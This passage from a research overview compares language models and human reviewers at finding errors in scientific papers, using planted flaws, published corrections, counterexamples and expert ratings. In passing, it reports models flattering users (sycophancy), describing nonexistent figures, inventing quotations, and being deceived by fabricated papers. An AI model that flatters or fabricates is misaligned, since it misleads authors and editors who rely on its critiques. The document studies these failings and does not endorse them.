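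The original experiment is well known, so descriptions of its errors might have been in the models' training data. The team therefore prepared a second set of papers, from randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. According to a Russian news report, Гоменюк (2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, Opus 5.5 detected 99% of serious errors, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per paper on average.

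Memorising the old papers cannot explain the results on the new ones, although a model that had memorised the list of 14 error types could still use it to look for errors. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told who had written them. The key left less room to favour another Anthropic model, such as Opus 5.5, than an open-ended judgment of quality would.

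Even the weakest of the 15 models found about twice as many errors as the human reviewers did in the same papers. The human reviewers did not know that errors had been planted, and they were doing an ordinary review, which involves more than finding flaws. But reviewers consistently miss errors in experiments of this kind. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In another trial, cited in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one of nine errors.

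The 68% figure helps most in interpreting Dycke and Gurevych's result, because their automatic reviewers had to notice the same kind of flaw, a conclusion that the results do not support. Most human reviewers in the older trial missed it too. A reviewer who misses such a flaw may be reading the way people usually read, rather than lacking the ability to reason about it.

The biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that models are good at spotting errors but objects that the clinical trial experiment has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. Journals usually require authors to answer every comment, and Li has seen a model make more than thirty points about a single paper. A detection rate doesn't measure the work of answering them. This is a good reason not to replace human reviewers based on this result, but it doesn't weaken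 the evidence that models can find methodological errors.

The type of error matters more for judging whether models find reasoning flaws. The planted flaws included a biased procedure for assigning patients to groups, which undermines a trial's conclusion. Гоменюк also mentions ethical approval, which does not affect whether the treatment worked. Medical researchers have long-established checklists for trials, so a critic can find many such errors by comparing a paper with a checklist. FLAWS has no such checklist, because each error undermines a claim specific to one paper. The gap between 39% and 99% therefore reflects the choice of errors as well as a year of progress in models.

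Another 2026 test, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had much less favourable results. It reports that model reviewers failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that the researchers had not given them. Any criticism based on a nonexistent figure would be a false alarm, since it would be about something the paper doesn't contain.

### Harsh verdicts on published papers

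Models do not always inflate scores. Hamroun (October 2026) had four models review 200 articles from 20 leading journals, and they asked for major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the 800 reviews. Detection rates for planted flaws ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

Those journals had accepted every article, but acceptance means that editors and referees thought a paper good enough to publish, and the human experiments above show how much referees miss. A review could ask for major revision because of a real flaw that nobody had noticed. It could also make only correct criticisms but give them too much weight, so that its verdict was too harsh even though no criticism was false. The acceptances therefore don't show that about three quarters of the reviews were false alarms.

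Zubeldia and colleagues provide some evidence on the individual criticisms by checking what models wrote about unaltered preprints. When GPT-5.5 wrote an ordinary referee's report on astrophysics papers, 8.7% of its definite complaints were clearly false, compared with 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. If reviews of journal articles are similar, most complaints in a harsh review are not plainly wrong. However, the rate varies greatly by subject. Across the leading systems, the checks rejected only 3% of general complaints, but 30% of the mathematical complaints about astrophysics papers and 67% of those about machine-learning papers. Other models and a computer algebra program did the checking, so these rates are uncertain.

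Harsh verdicts have another weakness, even if every criticism is true. Suppose half the papers in a pile have a serious planted flaw, and a model recommends major revision for all of them and for three quarters of the others. Only 57% of the papers it sends back have the planted flaw, hardly better than the 50% an editor would get by picking at random. When a model recommends major revision for most good papers, the recommendation gives an editor little information, so the editor has to read the criticisms.

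A low detection rate would make the verdicts even less useful. If a model found only a fifth of the planted flaws and still sent most papers back, it would usually have to be doing so for reasons other than those flaws. A developer who makes a reviewer less flattering has not necessarily made it better at finding errors.

### Asking for errors instead of a review

Some of the gap between these results could be explained by the prompts, since Dycke and Gurevych asked models to review papers and Xi and colleagues asked them to find errors. In an early test that Xi and colleagues describe, Liu and Shah (2023) put one deliberate error into each of 13 short papers. GPT-4 was poor at finding the errors when asked to review a paper, and better when asked specifically to look for errors.

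Zubeldia and colleagues ran a larger comparison with newer models. They tested their one-sentence prompt against their 978-line one, which has instructions for checking mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems. The table gives the share of planted errors that each system found. Claude Code is an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.7 and can run programs and fetch papers.

| System | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
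|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

Most systems did much better when the prompt asked for checks. Claude Code had the same tools in both conditions, but with the short prompt it only read the astrophysics papers and replied. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 substantial programs to check the papers' figures. A model can therefore do poorly on an ordinary review request because it did not check, rather than because it was unable to find the error.

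The gains are probably larger than a user could expect on other kinds of flaw. The long prompt includes checks of mathematics, numbers, citations and general issues, which are exactly the four categories of error that the researchers planted. A user who doesn't know what is wrong with a paper can't write such a targeted prompt. The gains did not depend on the prompt's length, since GPT-5.5's detection rate on the astrophysics papers was 68.9% with a concise version and 61.3% with the full 978 lines.

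The long prompt, which asks for errors, also raised the false-alarm rate on the unaltered machine-learning papers for all three models when they worked without tools, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. GPT-5.5 made fewer false complaints with the long prompt (9, down from 12), but its total number of definite complaints fell from 131 to 69, so a larger share were false. The general complaints that disappeared had mostly been unlikely to be false. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the reader cares more about false complaints or missed errors.

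*PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) reports that adding a search for errors to the process of writing a full review made model reviews more critical, better at telling papers apart, and more closely tied to identifiable problems in the technical work and the argument.

### Changing only the wording or the framing

The harmless copies in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment show how stable a critique is when the argument stays the same. The average changes in score, praise and attention to logic were close to zero for most reviewers, but the individual criticisms changed a good deal. The researchers compared the statements in each review with those in the review of a harmless copy, using a sample of 48 papers. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of statements two reviews share divided by the total number of distinct statements across both.

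The index ranged from 0.27 for DeepReviewer, a fine-tuned model, to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini with the generic prompt. For two reviews of the same length, an index of 0.57 means they share about 73% of their statements, and 0.27 means about 43%. An author who corrected some spelling and resubmitted could therefore get a substantially different list of objections.

It's not clear that the models were responding to the spelling. The researchers set the general-purpose models to produce their most likely output each time but left the fine-tuned ones on their default settings, which may have allowed random variation. A small change early in a review can also alter everything after it. A comparison with repeated reviews of an identical paper would separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a single critique is only one sample of the critiques the model could have produced, so the absence of an objection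 is weak evidence that the text is sound.

Persuasive writing is more worrying because it can push scores in a consistent direction. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites 2026 work by Li and colleagues in which rhetorical edits that preserved a paper's content changed AI reviewers' scores. It also describes a study by Jiang and colleagues in which AI reviewers accepted, in some tests, up to 82% of fabricated papers designed to deceive them. That figure is the worst case from a deliberate attack, so it doesn't measure how often a model would accept an honest but flawed paper. Still, a reviewer that verified the arguments should have accepted fewer of the fabricated papers.

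In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the author's identity made very little difference to the models' reviews. Adding figures to the text raised scores slightly, which might be reasonable because figures are part of a paper's evidence, but the models also found fewer of the errors.

Apart from an author's identity, a critique may also reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. They kept each text the same but added a sentence in which the user said they liked it, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. The feedback was more positive when the user liked the text or claimed to have written it, and more negative when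 the user disliked it or denied having written it.

This fails the paired test, because the argument itself had not changed. An official who asked one of those assistants about "my memo on speed cameras" could expect a kinder critique than a colleague who said someone else had written it. The assistants date from 2023, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current models. Zhu and colleagues' harsh prompt also changed the tone of a critique, but it did so by changing the request. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with a model's general level of praise, but a model can be severe on average and still be sycophantic if it is more severe about texts that the user dislikes.

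### Planted flaws and natural ones

Experimenters largely control how hard planted flaws are to find. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models caught nearly all of them, and Litvak then made the test harder by deleting information. Xi and colleagues made theirs harder by keeping only the errors that a strong model had missed. A detection rate of 40% or 90% therefore applies only to the errors tested and does not estimate how many flaws a model would find in the next paper it reads.

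Results on one set of errors don't always hold on another. *PaperAudit-Bench* reports that small models trained on its planted errors became competitive at detecting them. But when Zubeldia and colleagues ran the project's detector on their own papers, it found 2.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning. The commercial tool Refine.ink, which caught 57 of Litvak's 100 errors, was among the best systems on study design, statistics and internal consistency, but among the weakest on causal inference and generalisability. Most of the flaws in the original camera memo fall into those last two categories.

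Dycke and Gurevych accept that the flaws they planted probably differ from those in real papers, but still argue that a reviewer who fails their test will also fail on real papers. This claim is too strong, because many real papers have cruder flaws than a changed word in a claim, and a reviewer might notice those. They are more convincing when they caution that success on planted flaws would not guarantee success on real ones.

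One reason is that editing a sound paper tends to leave a contradiction behind. If an experimenter changes a result in a table, the discussion may still describe the old result, and a model can catch the error by comparing passages, without understanding the subject. Researchers who make a mistake themselves usually believe their own argument, so their abstract, tables and discussion may all agree. Nothing in the town's original memo contradicts its claim that the cameras prevented twelve crashes, so the critic has to think of the comparison that the town never made.

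Omissions are the closest planted equivalent, and they were the hardest errors in Litvak's test. The best single system had a total of 71. Combining all the general-purpose models raised the total to 91, evidently because different models miss different things, and adding the two commercial tools raised it to 93. But in one paper Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged their absence. Without those statements, a careful human reviewer would want to know whether the researchers had tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked.

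Some flaws leave no sign in the text. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a test by Luo and colleagues in which auditors judged whether papers written by automated research systems had hidden methodological failures, either natural or induced. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when auditors had the records of how the research was done.

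## Searches for real errors in published papers

Researchers have also run models on unaltered papers and used human review or proofs to check the errors the models reported. Models have found real errors, including some that invalidate a paper's main result, but most of the confirmed errors are small.

### Local slips and failures of the main inference

A local slip is an error that a reader can check by looking at one or two passages and that the author can correct without giving up the conclusion. The camera memo would contain one if it gave 40 crashes in its text and 41 in a table. A failure of the main inference leaves the conclusion unsupported. The memo has this flaw because it gives no figures for junctions without cameras. Pointing out either kind of error counts as a correct criticism, so a critic with high precision may be reporting only slips.

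An error's location doesn't show whether it is a surface issue or a reasoning flaw. A wrong sign in an equation is usually a slip, but it is fatal if the theorem depends on that sign. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected them, and the correction notes include both kinds of error. In one note, the authors report a mistaken calculation in a lemma (a preliminary result used in a larger proof) and add that the main results are unchanged. In a note on another paper, the authors say that the proof of a lemma is wrong and that nobody now knows whether the main result is true.

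### Errors that authors had admitted

The early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark built from 83 recent papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 59 led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the 91 errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and the other eight models found 6% or less.

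The 6.1% could understate o3's precision, because the researchers counted every unlisted error as a false alarm. To check this, experts reviewed o3's and Gemini's reports on two of the papers. In one, they found a real error that was not on the list, a surface area given in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. The other paper was a mathematics manuscript that its authors had withdrawn because of a gap in its core arguments. Both models criticised only the section that the gap did not affect.

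About two thirds of the errors in SPOT led to a correction rather than a retraction, so most were probably repairable. The retractions mostly involved equations and proofs.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested newer systems on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the harder ones, found 89.7%. In a paper on Banach spaces, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that also invalidated the main theorem.

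The team lists these results beside o3's 21.1%, which exaggerates the progress. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including 27 cases of duplicated or manipulated images, where o3 found none even with four attempts. o3 found 34.6% of the 48 errors that a reader could detect without the figures. The newer study also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of the error, although a human checked its grades.

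Other tests on real errors have been less favourable. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) introduced a set of papers that their authors had withdrawn. Teo and colleagues ran their reviewing system on this set, and the system's reviews matched the stated reason for withdrawal in 16% of cases, or 26% when the judge also accepted a similar complaint. The same system had caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims.

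That gap suggests that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, but the withdrawn papers were also mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted contradictions were in AI papers. Withdrawal notes can also be vague. The only explanation in one was that Lemma 9 was flawed, and the strict judge gave no credit to a review that had questioned the algorithm in that lemma. The system also ran on Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model.

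Barkallah and colleagues tested the small model GPT-5.4 mini on 100 corrected papers with 109 known errors. The model missed about 40% of the errors, even when they pooled eight runs. It also reported several errors per paper that were not in the authors' notes. Some of these may be real, because authors can only list the mistakes they know about, so the measured precision is a lower bound.

To measure precision better, the team used 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed in detail. In one run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the referees' 24 objections, and 76% of its own objections matched one of theirs. A match here required the right reason as well as the right place. When the model broke each proof into small blocks and checked them separately, it found 66% of the referees' objections at about the same precision.

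### An audit of published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model listed objective errors, such as wrong formulas and contradictions, and a second copy removed those it classified as false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one error in 99.2% of the papers.

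The researchers then checked all 316 errors that the tool had reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). Because the tool was their own, they may have been inclined to judge it favorably. False alarms typically came from unusual notation or from faults in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the tool flagged a formula that was correct in the original.

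Most of the confirmed errors in this audit were local slips. The human checkers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed errors substantive. Those 86 were 27% of all the errors the tool had reported. The share that undermined a paper's main inference was smaller, because the researchers also counted errors as substantive if they might merely confuse a typical reader, such as a dataset described as a hundred times its real size. The 60 papers were also not typical, because the researchers chose them from the roughly 27% of papers in which the tool had reported at least one potentially substantive error.

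In a more ordinary case, a paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in its text and 1,000 in a table. One of the most serious errors was in a paper on optimal control, which used a ratio between two probability distributions that does not exist when one of them puts all its weight on a single point. This error invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

The checker's instructions also ruled out comments on experimental design, so it would have had to ignore the camera memo's missing comparison. Its 83.2% precision is therefore weak evidence of how well models criticise empirical arguments of that kind.

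### Counterexamples in mathematics

In mathematics, a counterexample can confirm some criticisms without relying on a checker's opinion. A theorem claims that its conclusion holds in every case that meets its assumptions, so a counterexample, which is a single case that meets the assumptions but breaks the conclusion, proves the theorem false as stated.

One of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues audited claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. (A matrix M has this property if xᵀMx is at least zero for every vector x.) The checker flagged the claim as false, and a small example confirms that it is. Suppose A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and B has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Both are positive semidefinite. Their product AB has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and for x = (1, −2) the value of xᵀABx is −1, so AB is not positive semidefinite.

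In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a large-scale study he co-authored for MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of papers from the preprint site arXiv and looked for explicit counterexamples. The table shows the share of papers in each category.

| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
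|---|---|---|
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Literal gap: the intent is clear, but the statement is false as written | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |

Most of the errors here are small too. The model reported a counterexample in almost two thirds of the earlier papers, but only about one in eleven of those papers had a major error. For example, a theorem stated for all whole numbers might fail only for zero. Pointing this out is correct, but it rarely matters more than an edit. A counterexample therefore shows that a claim is false as stated, but someone still has to judge how much the error matters.

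Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified and classified by severity" but does not say who or what did this. This matters because a proposed counterexample that violates one of a theorem's assumptions does not refute the theorem, and a second model checking it could misread a definition in the same way as the first.

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers in the *Annals*, a leading journal, into a formal language and had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes in the translations. In seven of the papers, the models found that the original theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. The researchers reviewed the findings by hand. The models also found errors in 11 of the translations.

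The fall in major errors from about 6% to 1.5% has several possible explanations. Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. In August and September, over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI. Gehrunger also suggests that models may have more trouble finding errors in partly AI-generated arguments, in which case they would have missed some errors.

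Major errors fell by three quarters, minor ones by about half and literal gaps by about a fifth. This pattern would appear if authors ran a check and fixed the serious problems first. However, the later rate of major errors, 1.46% of 137 papers, amounts to only two papers. The earlier rate would have given about eight, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in a hundred. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and a different mix of fields in the later papers could account for some of it.

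A search for counterexamples will also miss a flawed proof of a true theorem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI proof checker, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had overlooked. The main conclusions survived revision, and if they are true, they have no counterexamples to find.

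Models sometimes refute a published paper's main result. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist asked several models to check four published theory papers with known errors. One was a 1985 paper by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, and its error had gone unnoticed for more than 40 years. ChatGPT Pro did best and occasionally produced counterexamples and corrected proofs. But the economist cautions against concluding from a quick skim of the transcripts that the model would have found the errors on its own.

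### Confirmation and missed errors

Counts of reported errors mean very little unless someone confirms the errors. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three openly available models reported "clear errors" in most of the journal articles they were given. The number of claims depended much more on the model than on the journal. In a manual check of some of these claims, some were wrong, some were right but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and others were plausible.

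*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports error rates for tens of thousands of mathematics papers but no systematic human check of the findings. The rates therefore measure how often the system reported errors rather than the true error rate. The system reported errors in seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and in four of those cases the model's own argument was also judged wrong. The paper also gives the error rate in category theory as both 0% and 6.1%.

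Authors can confirm an error by fixing it. Jayaram and colleagues offered Google's tool to people preparing submissions to two computer science conferences. Among survey respondents, 35.4% at the machine-learning conference ICML and 11.6% at the theory conference STOC said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. The tool had reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, but only 857 people responded, and authors it had helped may have been more likely to reply. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes similar corrections to FrontierMath, a set of 350 problems for testing models. After an AI-assisted review, its owners revised 135 problems and removed 12.

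Good precision in these audits does not show how many errors the models missed. Benchmarks of admitted errors give a detection rate only for errors that someone has already noticed. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in their own papers to estimate how many the checker would miss. It found 60% of them, but that rate may not hold for natural errors.

Even repeated reviews by language models can miss a fatal error. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, one mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to repair a proof after OSVerify found a major error in it. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong with the repaired proof. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof.

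## Scientists' ratings of individual criticisms

The searches for real errors mostly tested whether a reported error existed, and many of the confirmed errors were trivial. In a May 2026 study, Kim and colleagues also had scientists judge whether each of the models' criticisms mattered, and applied the same rules to human reviewers' criticisms of the same papers. The study is the most direct test of whether models' criticisms are substantive.

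### How the comparison worked

The team chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, including 73 from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the journal had published the reviewers' reports and the authors had posted their original manuscript online, so the models could read the same version as the human reviewers. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers close to their own specialties. About half of the scientists were faculty members and nine were doctoral students.

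Human reviewers don't follow a fixed format, so the researchers split each of their reports into single criticisms by hand, at bullet points or at words such as "First" and "Second." The models' criticisms were already separate because the prompt required a claim followed by quotations, with a comment on each.

The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, working as agents that could open the paper's files and run its code. Their prompt limited each review to five criticisms. It also had instructions to include only significant problems, to leave out anything they were unsure of, and to write nothing if they found no significant problem, along with a warning that experts would check their claims. The models averaged 4.2 criticisms per review, and the human reviewers averaged 8.8.

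Two criticisms of a paper on simulating how molecules move show how much the formats differed. A human reviewer wrote, in two sentences, that one figure should include a comparison with another common simulation method, or that the text should at least mention it. A model wrote that the paper's method could fail when the molecular shapes it had learned from were too similar. It quoted the paper, the line of code that passed the data to a standard routine without a safeguard, and the warning about this failure in the routine's documentation. It also reported that the code crashed on a small test case.

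Both criticisms go beyond surface issues. A specialist could read the human criticism in seconds and know what to do. The model's criticism takes much longer to read, but it gives the reader a way to check it, and it casts doubt on the paper's claim that the method can run unattended.

After rating all the criticisms of a paper for correctness, significance and evidence, the scientists named its best and worst human reviewers.

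### Less often correct, more often significant

The table gives averages across papers, with each paper weighted equally. The last column is the share of criticisms that were correct, sufficiently supported and at the highest level of significance.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
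| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 20. Claude's and Gemini's leads were small enough to be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

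The top-rated human reviewer is a demanding baseline because the scientists picked the best reviewer for each paper after rating everyone's criticisms. Their choice partly reflects which reviewer they happened to agree with on that paper, which an editor can't know in advance.

A critic can be wrong more often and still have a higher share of useful criticisms if it makes fewer trivial ones. Pooling the ratings from all the papers gives this breakdown of 100 typical criticisms:

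| Rating | Top-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or unclear | 6 | 13 |
| Correct, but better left out | 15 | 7 |
| Marginally significant | 29 | 21 |
| Significant | 50 | 59 |

About a fifth of the criticisms from each source were wrong or not worth making. Of these, the top-rated human's were mostly trivial and GPT-5.2's were mostly wrong. Authors can deal with a trivial remark in a minute, but a false objection may take a page to rebut, and an editor who can't check it may reject a good paper because of it. GPT-5.2's higher score is therefore more useful to authors, who know their paper, than to a reader who has to trust the critique.

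The percentages also don't show how many criticisms each reviewer made. Based on the pooled counts, the top-rated human reviewer made about ten criticisms per paper, of which five met all three criteria. GPT-5.2 made about four, of which two or three met all three. An author would get about twice as many valuable criticisms from the human's review, but would have more to read.

### Flaws that the models found

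The scientists could also comment on the reviews in their own words. Kim and colleagues sorted 132 comments on the models' strengths by subject. The most common subjects were statistics and methods (45), reading the code (28) and specialist knowledge (27). Several of the criticisms that the scientists praised concerned a paper's central argument.

One paper described a wireless health-monitoring patch that took up to 800 readings a second. Gemini found that the program supplied with the paper paused for half a second in each cycle, which would allow only about two readings a second. The scientist who rated this criticism wrote that the paper's core data would be wrong if the code was right. But the authors may have used a different program for their measurements.

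In a paper on predicting which proteins interact, Gemini found that the paper's program fed its own predictions for the test cases back into the network it used to predict those same cases. GPT-5.2 found that the program also chose its final model by test score. Either practice can make a method look more accurate than it is. Scientists checked the code and confirmed both problems.

Another paper estimated how many people had died from heat and cold during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gemini pointed out that COVID-19 had already killed many of the frailest people, so the paper might overestimate later deaths from heat and cold. A rater called this one of the most insightful criticisms in all the reviews of that paper. As with the missing comparison in the camera memo, the critic had to think of something the authors had left out.

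### How much the reviewers overlapped

To measure overlap, the team distinguished a criticism's target, the part of the paper it addresses, from the specific objection. Two readers of the camera memo would share a target but make different criticisms if both addressed the 30% fall in crashes, but one objected that there were no figures for other junctions and the other asked for a graph.

GPT-5.4 compared about 65,000 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it was right 92.7% of the time about whether the two made the same point. The researchers corrected for its mistakes with this formula:

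true rate = (observed rate − 0.032) / 0.84

The 0.032 is how often the judge called two different criticisms the same, and 0.84 is the rate at which it recognised real matches (0.871) minus 0.032. For two human reviewers, the correction lowered the share of matching pairs from 6.0% to 3.4%. For two different models, the share was 21%.

The difference in review length explains part of this gap. Suppose two reviewers make eight criticisms each and share two of them. They share a quarter of their criticisms, but only 2 of the 64 possible pairs (3%) match. If they made four each and shared one, they would still share a quarter, but 1 of the 16 pairs (6%) would match. Halving the length of both reviews therefore doubles the rate, but the models' rate was six times the human rate.

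A count of distinct criticisms also shows heavy overlap. On 53 papers with three human and three model reviews each, the human reviewers made an average of 25.8 criticisms per paper, of which 11.5 had no match in the other two human reviews. The three models made 12.7, of which only 3.1 had no match in the other two model reviews. All three models criticized the paper on pandemic deaths, for example, for adding deaths from temperature to deaths from COVID-19 as if the two were independent.

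The models overlapped with human reviewers about as much as human reviewers did with each other. One model covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human covered 26%. Together, the three models addressed 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticized, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. That share rose to 59% for the human criticisms that met all three criteria.

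About 26% of the models' criticisms matched none made by humans. Of these, 82% were correct, about the same share as for the models' other criticisms. Forty-eight percent met all three criteria, matching the rate for the top-rated human.

The researchers also calculated what different panels of human and model reviewers would produce. Three humans produced 3.9 distinct criticisms per paper that met all three criteria. Replacing one human with a model left that figure unchanged but reduced the total number of criticisms from 25.8 to 21.4. Three models produced only 1.8 such criticisms, partly because their criticisms overlapped and partly because they could make at most 15 between them.

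### Sixteen recurring weaknesses

The researchers sorted 260 critical comments about the models into 16 categories.

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignores what the field accepts as normal | 54 |
| Makes harsh, out-of-scope or unrealistic demands | 46 |
| Says something is missing when the paper has it | 37 |
| Repeats the other models' points | 28 |
| Is vague, long-winded or offers no remedy | 24 |
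| Is trivial | 16 |
| Misunderstands a technical term | 13 |
| Relies on evidence published after the manuscript | 9 |
| Exaggerates small mismatches in code or text | 9 |
| Criticises a limitation the authors had admitted | 6 |
| Misreads a figure or caption | 6 |
| Misquotes or invents a quotation | 5 |
| Overlooks supplementary material | 3 |
| Ignores the authors' earlier work that the paper cites | 2 |
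| Misreads a table | 1 |
| Reads the text but not the figures | 1 |

Kim and colleagues describe these as weaknesses that human reviewers do not share, but they tallied only comments about models. In both comments about models ignoring the authors' earlier work, the commenter added that a human reviewer had made a similar criticism.

**Conventions of the field.** GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The rater agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the laboratory, CERN, keeps them internally and that nobody expects authors to publish them. An ecology paper projected species losses around the world using models in which the effects of interest explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity. Claude called these models weakly predictive, but the rater replied that 36% is impressive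 in ecology.

Some of these comments don't show that the model was wrong. A result of 36% may be excellent for ecology and still be a weak basis for a global projection. Another rater dismissed a criticism of a machine-learning paper because that field no longer cares much about statistical rigour, and a third dismissed one because it would apply to almost every laboratory study of toxicity that informs policy. Such criticisms are of little use to an editor choosing between papers in the same field, but someone who wants to know whether a paper's conclusion is true should take them seriously. Outsiders may be more likely than specialists to raise them.

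**Unrealistic demands.** A paper on brain disorders used maps of gene expression from healthy people to explain abnormalities in patients. Claude objected that the disorders might change gene expression. The rater accepted the point but called it unconstructive because the authors could not realistically fix the problem. That is a reasonable standard for advice to authors, but the flaw weakens the conclusion whether or not anyone can fix it.

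In other cases, the standard seems to have been too high. GPT-5.2 criticized a paper for not giving a complete, reproducible recipe for fitting the data in an optics experiment. The authors had already provided their datasets and averaged repeated measurements, and the rater asked, "What else could authors do?"

Some criticisms wrongly said that a paper lacked something. Claude wrote that a study of future air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in eight lines and an equation. Gemini reported that a paper on a powerful MRI scanner did not describe its imaging methods, but the paper described them in a passage without a subheading. The claim that the camera memo has no earlier crash figure is the same kind of false objection.

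The researchers attribute this weakness to memory. When an agent's working record grew too long, the software summarised the earlier parts and could lose details. But the amount of text a model can hold at once doesn't seem to fully explain the weakness. Gemini could hold about five times as much as Claude, yet it drew 15 of the 37 comments in this category, compared with 13 for Claude and 9 for GPT-5.2. The missing subheading also looks more like careless reading than forgetting.

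The models sometimes inflated minor issues. GPT-5.2 made a full criticism out of an apparent typing error in a caption, 1,000 instead of 100. In a study of air pollution from different industries, Claude correctly noted that the authors had treated cement differently from other sectors. The rater pointed out that cement contributed so little to the total that the difference could not change the conclusions. A quick calculation would have shown this, but Claude stopped after finding the inconsistency.

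Some criticisms failed because of how the experiment was set up. For example, Claude challenged a 2022 claim using a paper published two years later. The rater accepted the substance of the criticism and marked it incorrect only because the paper came after the claim. A model reviewing a new manuscript could not make this mistake.

### How far to trust the ratings

The raters agreed on significance only about 60% of the time, on a three-level scale. Random disagreement makes differences between reviewers harder to detect, so it would not by itself make the models score higher, but a bias shared by many raters could.

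The scientists could tell which criticisms came from models because the format was recognizable and each paper's survey referred to the AI reviewers by number. Knowing this, some may have rated the models more harshly and others more generously. The format probably raised the models' ratings for evidence, since their prompt required quotations and nobody had asked the human reviewers for any.

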